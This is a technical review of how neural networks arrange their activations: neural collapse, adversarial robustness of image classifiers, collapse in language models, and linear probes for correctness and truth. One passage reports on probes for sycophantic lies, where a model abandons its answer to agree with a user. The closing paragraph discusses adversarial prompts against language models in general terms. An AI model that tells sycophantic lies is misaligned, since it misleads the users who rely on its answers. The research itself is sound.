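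A target ratio slightly above one leaves the classes close together relative to their scatter. If the classes all have the same scatter, a ratio of 1.1 means that the distance between two class means is only about 0.45 times the distance from a typical vector to its own class mean. Such classes can still be linearly separable, because the scatter is spread over many dimensions and the difference between the means lies in a few. In a collapsed layer the ratio would be infinite. Ren and colleagues' loss therefore penalises a layer whose classes are too compact as much as one whose classes are too mixed, although they say that it promotes compact classes.

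The experiment used a fully connected network with 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 1,000 tanh units and ten outputs. The data were MNIST and a greyscale version of CIFAR-10 shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels. The network's accuracy was similar to that of a network trained in the usual way, and fell more slowly under FGSM and Gaussian noise. Deeper layers were more robust than earlier ones.

FGSM and noise are weak tests. Mustafa and colleagues' network had even higher accuracy under FGSM (67.7%) than under their weak version of PGD. Tanh units also flatten out for large inputs, which can make gradients uninformative. The loss gives little reason to expect robustness, because the ratio d_F/d_B doesn't change when a layer stretches all distances equally. Testing with AutoAttack on full-colour CIFAR-10 would resolve much of the uncertainty about robustness.

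Ren and colleagues also attribute their network's robustness to how the variance of its activations is divided among directions. Sorted from largest to smallest, the variances fall roughly as a power of their rank. When they fall steeply, a few directions hold nearly all the variation, so fine detail in the picture has little influence. The smaller variances fell faster in the network trained with their method than in the ordinary network.

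One of these researchers, Haiping Huang, had examined this link earlier. In *Relationship between manifold smoothness and adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, Jiang, Zhou and Huang (2020) trained ReLU networks on MNIST with a separate loss at each layer. The variances fell more steeply in deeper layers, and those layers also withstood more Gaussian noise. Under FGSM, the relation between steepness and accuracy was less simple and changed direction. They added the perturbations to each layer's input rather than to the pixels, which makes the layers hard to compare. If activations are larger in deep layers, noise of a fixed size matters less there, whatever the shape of the clusters.

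### What adversarial training does to the clusters

*A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) counts adversarial training among the few defences that have kept any advantage when attackers adapt to them. Adversarial training isn't designed to shape clusters, so the clusters it produces are a useful guide to which parts of the geometry matter for robustness.

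Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared ordinary and robust networks in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*. In ordinary networks, small attacks destroyed the symmetric arrangement of the classes, and attacked pictures moved from one class's corner to another's. Adversarially trained networks also collapsed, but their attacked pictures formed their own symmetric arrangement, aligned with that of the unaltered pictures. A classifier that picks the nearest class mean was therefore robust too.

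Robust and non-robust networks both gather unaltered pictures into tight, evenly spaced clusters, so these clusters can't be what makes a network robust. This agrees with the failure of the losses designed to produce such clusters to make networks robust. The robust networks differ in where attacked pictures land in activation space.

Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, measured this around single pictures. They took 100 ImageNet pictures, made 50 FGSM versions of each from random starting points within a budget of 8/255, and followed each group of 50 through the layers. They estimated a group's width as its effective radius times the square root of its effective dimension. The groups widened with depth in an ordinary ResNet50, but their width stayed roughly stable in an adversarially trained one.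 This is direct evidence that adversarial training limits the stretch, the part of the inequality that the cluster-shaping losses left out.

When Dapello and colleagues attacked the pictures with PGD, the clusters for whole classes grew wider and their centres became more correlated in every network. The change was largest in the ordinary network and smallest in the adversarially trained one.

Tramèr and colleagues cite a related finding that in adversarially trained networks, it is hard to perturb a picture until its class scores match those of a picture from another class, while in ordinary networks it is easy. Adversarial training also lowers the dimension of the region that a network assigns to each class, and it reduces superposition in toy models.

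### Hiding a perturbation in noise

Dapello and colleagues found that noise inside a network protects it in a different way. They studied networks whose first stage imitates the primary visual cortex, with fixed filters and random noise in the responses. The groups of attacked pictures widened and became thoroughly entangled at the noisy stage, so the network didn't limit how far the attacks stretched them.

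The noise protected the network by making even an unaltered picture produce a cloud of activation vectors at this stage. A small perturbation moves the activation vector to a point already inside that cloud, and the later layers have learned to give the whole cloud the same label. To test this, Dapello and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell responses to attacked versions of a picture from noisy responses to the original. The classifier did little better than chance for small perturbations and improved as the perturbations grew.

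The drawback of noise is that the clouds of different classes also begin to overlap. On CIFAR-10, more noise steadily lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures and made the classes less separable, while accuracy under attack was highest at an intermediate noise level. A speech network that recognises 793 words followed the same pattern, and at the best noise level it was only slightly less robust than an adversarially trained version.

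Random responses can also make gradients uninformative, so Dapello and colleagues averaged the gradient over several noisy runs at each step of the attack. The speech network also kept some of its robustness when they switched the noise off after training, which uninformative gradients can't easily explain. The tests covered only small perturbations, with a maximum budget of 1/255 for the ImageNet class measurements.

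### When accuracy and geometry disagree

In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) report a case where measuring how far an attack moves activation vectors ranks defences differently from measuring accuracy. The two rankings should match if robustness depends on how far the vectors move. They trained 48 small networks on 1,000 MNIST digits, three in the ordinary way and 45 adversarially, with one adversarially trained network for each combination of three one-step attacks, five budgets and three random starts.

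To measure geometry, they reduced the last hidden layer's activations to three dimensions and compared each attacked digit's position with that of its original. Displacement is the average distance between the two positions, divided by the typical distance between ordinary digits. They also recorded how often the original was among the attacked digit's ten nearest neighbours.

When each network was tested against the attack it had been trained on, the networks trained on the attack labelled ℓ∞ lost the least accuracy. But at the three highest budgets, these networks had the largest displacement, averaged over all three attacks. At the highest budget, the original was among the ten nearest neighbours only 30% of the time. The FGSM-trained networks had the smallest displacement.

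The three attacks differed greatly in strength, though. All of them start from the gradient g, and FGSM moves every pixel by the full ε. The ℓ∞ attack instead adds ε · g / |g|∞, so only the pixel with the largest gradient moves by ε and the others move in proportion. With a gradient of (4, 1, −1, 2) and ε = 0.1, FGSM adds (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1), while the ℓ∞ attack adds (0.1, 0.025, −0.025, 0.05). Both change each pixel by at most ε, but on a whole digit, where most gradients are small, the ℓ∞ attack's perturbation is much shorter.

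The table shows the effect at the highest budget. Accuracy losses are in percentage points.

| Attack used in training | Average ℓ2 length of that attack | Accuracy lost to that attack | Accuracy lost to FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2.63 | 32.6 | 32.6 |
| ℓ2 | 1.50 | 39.8 | 41.2 |
| ℓ∞ (scaled gradient) | 0.64 | 17.3 | 72.1 |
| None | – | – | 85.6 |

The network that seemed most robust was tested on perturbations only a quarter as long as FGSM's. When all the networks are tested with FGSM, it ranks last among the defended ones, and accuracy puts the three kinds of training in the same order as displacement does. Most of the disagreement between accuracy and displacement therefore comes from the unequal tests.

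Under FGSM at this budget, training on the scaled gradient reduced the accuracy loss by 16% and the displacement by 28%, from 0.414 to 0.300. The two reductions can differ because accuracy changes only when a digit crosses the decision boundary. A defence can therefore reduce the displacement considerably and still leave most digits on the wrong side.

Testing every network with the same attack can also favour networks trained on that attack. The FGSM-trained networks kept 53.3% accuracy under FGSM but only 38.9% under the ℓ2 attack, even though the ℓ2 perturbations are shorter overall. The ℓ2-trained networks did best under the ℓ2 attack, with 49.9%. Ismalej and colleagues used only one-step attacks on small networks, so their accuracies and displacements don't show what a stronger attack would do.

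### The best robust accuracy

RobustBench now tests submitted defences with AutoAttack. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes how it also lists the best known accuracy for each defence, in case another attack has given a better estimate. The top CIFAR-10 network in April 2026 had a robust accuracy of 73.71%, and it relies on adversarial training with extra synthetic pictures, not on a loss that positions class clusters.

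Cluster losses have given at most small gains when added to adversarial training. Mao and colleagues (2019) added a loss that pulls each attacked picture towards ordinary pictures of its own class and away from the class it was mistaken for. Croce and Hein measured 47.41% accuracy under attack for Mao and colleagues' network, 3.4 points higher than for Mądry and colleagues'. Unlike the losses that failed, this one acts on attacked pictures, so it affects how far an attack can move them. More data has made a larger difference. The best network in Croce and Hein's comparison, at 59.53%, had trained on extra unlabelled pictures.

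## Does the picture hold in language models?

A language model is also a classifier. It reads a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its readout scores every token that could come next. Each token in the vocabulary is the label of a class, and the members of that class are all the contexts that come just before the token.

*Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists four usual conditions for neural collapse, and ordinary language training meets none of them. There are too many classes, since the paper's training set of children's stories has 29,233 different tokens and its largest models have 1,024 units in the last hidden layer. Some tokens are far more common than others, and most models go through their training text only a few times. The labels are also ambiguous. Over half of the training sequences begin "Once upon a time", and only about three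 quarters of those continue with a comma. Identical contexts have the same activation vector, so one point belongs to several classes and no boundary can separate them. The best a model can do is give the comma a probability of about 0.75 after that phrase.

A "small change" also needs a new definition for text, because a token can't change slightly the way a pixel value can. It can only be replaced by a different token. Counting changed tokens is a poor measure, because adding "not" reverses a sentence's meaning while a complete paraphrase preserves it. Distance between the tokens' input vectors is another possible measure, but most points between those vectors don't correspond to any token. For most purposes, a change is harmless if it preserves the meaning, and no norm measures whether it does.

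### Which parts of collapse appear with scale

Wu and Papyan trained language models with 3.4 to 205 million weights and measured versions of the four collapse properties. They also trained 21 models of one size that differed only in the order of the training data, to see which properties correlate with lower loss on new text. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in that loss that each property accounts for.

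| Property | Change in larger models | R² at fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| Scatter within classes | Falls | 0.19 |
| Equal lengths of class means | Improves | 0.03 |
| Equal angles between class means | Angles vary more | 0.22 |
| Even spread of class means over a sphere | Improves | 0.49 |
| Readout weights line up with class means | Little change | 0.32 |
| Readout picks the nearest class mean | More often | 0.49 |

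Only the last two properties and the even spread over a sphere remain significantly linked with loss after a strict correction for the number of tests. All 21 models were small and were trained for one pass through the data.

The fall in scatter is less certain than it looks. For two classes with means m and m′ and average squared scatter s and s′, the measure is

(s + s′) / (2 |m − m′|⁴)

Doubling every activation multiplies the numerator by 4 and the denominator, which uses the fourth power of distance, by 16. The measure therefore falls to a quarter even though the arrangement hasn't changed. Wu and Papyan also report that class means get longer in wider models, which could produce part of the fall. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) describes this error in an earlier, withdrawn version of the same work. In that version, a measure of this form improved 145-fold with model size,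 but a factor of 64 came from the number of units. The trend was flat or slightly reversed when the measure used the square of the distance instead. The agreement between the readout and the nearest class mean is safer evidence because it doesn't depend on scale.

Abrahao then measured activations one layer before the last in 14 pretrained models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. In all but one, 79% to 91% of the variance was between contexts that precede the same token. Differences between tokens of the same category accounted for 4% to 13%, and differences between ten broad categories for 4% to 12%. The exception was GPT-2 XL, whose class means lay almost along one line. The shares did not change consistently with model size, although the largest model had about 100 times as many weights as the smallest.

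### Why the scatter remains

Abrahao argues that this scatter stores information about the context and isn't unfinished collapse. Suppose a category contains only "he" and "she". If every context in the category had the same activation vector, the readout would give "he" the same probability in all of them. To use the context, the model has to spread the vectors out. Let q be the probability of "he" in a given context and q̄ its average. Abrahao proves that the average squared distance D of the vectors from their mean satisfies

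D ≥ 16 q̄(1 − q̄) I / R²

Here, I is the information the context gives about the choice, and R is an upper limit on the distance between the readout's weight vectors for the two words. If q is 0.9 in half of the contexts and 0.1 in the other half, I is about 0.37. With R = 2, D must be at least 0.37. The smallest spread that actually gives these probabilities is 1.21, which occurs when the contexts lie at two points.

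This means a category can't shrink to one point. A token's own class could if the context always determined the next token, but ambiguous contexts prevent that. In the example, "he" sometimes follows contexts of the second kind too, so its class includes both points. Even with the smallest possible spread, 36% of the variance is between contexts that precede the same word.

In four of the models, Abrahao found that the means of a category's tokens were more spread out when the choice among those tokens depended more on context. This held even when the estimate of that dependence came from one model and the activations came from another. The scatter within single tokens, which makes up most of the variance, showed no such relation. The theorem therefore explains why a category can't collapse, but not how large most of the scatter is.

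### Groups by meaning

Neural collapse would also erase similarities in meaning. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis tested this in *Structure Before Collapse* (2026), using an artificial language in which each context has only one correct next token. A context such as "dark red, small circle" always leads to the label "red circle", and the training loss treats "red square" and "blue star" as equally wrong. Early in training, small transformers nevertheless placed contexts closer together if they shared a colour or a shape. After thousands more passes through the data, this pattern weakened and the labels moved towards equal distances from one another, especially in larger models.

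Pretrained models don't follow this course to the end. Abrahao tracked the Pythia models through training and found that the share of variance that lies between categories peaked at 15% to 21% within the first thousand steps, then fell to about 6%. It later rose by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in four of the six model sizes. In natural text, unlike in the artificial language, many contexts share possible next tokens. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) relates the arrangement of contexts and words to the pattern of which words follow which contexts, so related meanings can stay close together.

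Some concepts don't form clusters. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a post by Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, collects examples of concepts that form curves and loops, such as the months of the year arranged in a circle. In the post's own experiment, a small model predicted images of a car on a hill, and its activation vectors for the car's positions lay along a curve. Moving a vector along the curve moved the car smoothly, while moving it in a straight line between two positions produced garbled images. A nearest-mean rule would describe such a curve badly, because the mean of its points can lie where no real activation does.

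### Dimension through the layers

*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) notes that intrinsic dimension is easier to compare across layers in transformers than in convolutional networks, because transformer layers usually all have the same width. Studies usually find that it peaks in the middle layers. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) reports that the peak is much smaller for random text and absent in untrained models, so it reflects something learned about language. The peak also falls roughly where the activations start to be useful for tasks that depend on grammar and meaning.

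The dimension is low even at its peak. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates the peak at about 19 to 22 in six models with 768 to 2,048 units per layer, or 1% to 3% of the available dimensions. In GPT-2, the dimension then falls towards the last layer. This resembles the rise and fall that Ansuini and colleagues found in image classifiers, but the fall depends on the task. *The representation landscape of few-shot learning and fine-tuning in large language models* (2024) reports that when Llama and Mistral models answer multiple-choice questions, the dimension in the late layers is lower if the clusters there match the answer letters. Representing a few letters takes few dimensions, so a low value here is weak evidence of how the model represents language in general.

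### Correct and incorrect reasoning

In *CLUE*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) used correct and incorrect solutions as the classes, rather than tokens, and looked for clusters in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. At each layer, they subtracted the activation vector at the start of the reasoning from the one at its end. They averaged these differences separately over 10,000 correct and 10,000 incorrect solutions, which gave two centroids per layer. The problems came from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and MATH, a similar collection. Their method, CLUE, averages a new solution's distances to the correct and incorrect centroids over all layers, then gives it the label with the smaller average.

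They tested it on 64 solutions to each problem from later AIME competitions, generated by Nemotron-1.5B and Polaris-4B. The third column shows the accuracy of always guessing the more common class.

| Model and test | Solutions that were correct | Constant guess | CLUE | Correct solutions recognised | Incorrect solutions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, 2024 | 45.0% | 55.0% | 80.9% | 72.9% | 87.4% |
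| Nemotron, 2025 | 35.0% | 65.0% | 85.2% | 82.9% | 86.4% |
| Polaris, 2024 | 79.2% | 79.2% | 81.1% | 89.5% | 51.3% |
| Polaris, 2025 | 75.4% | 75.4% | 77.7% | 80.7% | 70.1% |

The method clearly works for Nemotron. For Polaris, it barely beats always guessing the same answer, though it recognises both kinds of solution better than chance.

The separation could partly reflect problem difficulty, since hard problems produce most of the wrong solutions. Choosing among solutions to the same problem controls for this. On AIME 2024, Nemotron's solution nearest to the "correct" centroid was right 66.7% of the time, compared with 45.0% for a random one. For Polaris, the same choice raised accuracy from 79.2% to 83.3%. A majority vote among Nemotron's 16 best-ranked solutions solved 70.0% of the 30 problems, four more problems than a vote among all 64 solutions (56.7%).

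Liang and colleagues plotted the activations along their two main directions of variation. Correct and incorrect solutions overlapped in the early layers, began to separate in the middle layers and formed distinct clusters in the final layers. The centroids also moved apart with depth, but this is weaker evidence because they didn't divide the distance by the scatter or by the size of the activations, which often grows with depth in transformers.

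The separation was much weaker outside mathematics. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Polaris's top-ranked solution was right 52.5% of the time, less often than a random one (55.2%). On a mixture of subjects including law, finance and physics, with centroids from the same mixture, CLUE correctly labelled 60.4% of Nemotron's answers. About 68% of those answers seem to have belonged to one class, so always guessing that class would have done better.

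Liang and colleagues suggest that training matters. They found weak separation in two models trained to imitate good solutions and stronger separation in two trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises the model's own attempts. The four models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that training caused the difference. The reinforcement-trained models could also rank solutions written by the others, after processing the text themselves. Nemotron's ranking raised another model's result from 76.7% to 80.0%, a gain of one problem in 30.

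### New topics and new wording

Linear probes for truth test more directly whether such a separation survives changes to the text. The usual score is AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true example above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means that the probe ranks every false example above every true one.

Adding "not" to a statement can make a truth probe fail in a model's early layers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on plain factual statements were nearly perfect from layer 4. On negated statements, the same probes scored about 0 in layers 4 to 10, then worked well in the middle layers. The early layers may separate familiar facts from unfamiliar ones before the model has processed the negation. High accuracy on one kind of sentence therefore doesn't show that a probe detects truth.

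Other changes of wording do less harm. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) finds that changing the register of medical questions leaves the truth direction largely intact. The direction still fails under negation and on a different collection of exam questions.

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's answers were correct on seven question sets. Probes transferred among three sets of general-knowledge questions but mostly failed to transfer between those sets and biology or mathematics. Training on six sets didn't produce a reliable probe for the seventh. In t-SNE plots, the activation vectors grouped mainly by task and only secondarily by whether the answer was right.

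*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found broader transfer in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes worked across statements about definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model gives up its original answer to agree with the user, and on statements made when the user expects falsehoods. A single probe trained on all these kinds of statements worked well on each. So a common direction exists, but a probe may need examples of each kind to find it. This is compatible with the failure on Azizian and colleagues' seventh set, which supplied no training examples.

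Both groups compared the directions of their probes. Azizian and colleagues found that most pairs had a cosine below 0.5, and *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports none above 0.31 for three tasks in five models. But probes with a low cosine can still score the data almost identically. Suppose activation vectors have a variance of 1 along one axis and 0.0001 along another. Probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine of −0.8, yet their scores have a correlation of 0.998, because the activations barely vary along the second axis. When Ying and colleagues weighted the cosine by the variance of the test data, it accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The probes do fail on new tasks, but nearly perpendicular weights aren't good evidence that a model represents truth separately for each task.

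### Adversarial prompts

Some researchers describe adversarial prompts as moving a request's activation vector away from those of similar requests, so the model no longer treats the requests alike. The probe results make this plausible, since a request's framing can change how a learned boundary classifies the content. But changes of topic and style also move activation vectors, so a shift alone doesn't explain a changed answer. The boundary a probe finds also may not be one the model uses. When Ying and colleagues moved activations along the truth directions specific to one kind of statement, the model became more confident in correct answers, but moving them along the general direction made the model slightly worse. In image classifiers, many attacks change the label while most of the picture's neighbours in activation space still come from its true class.
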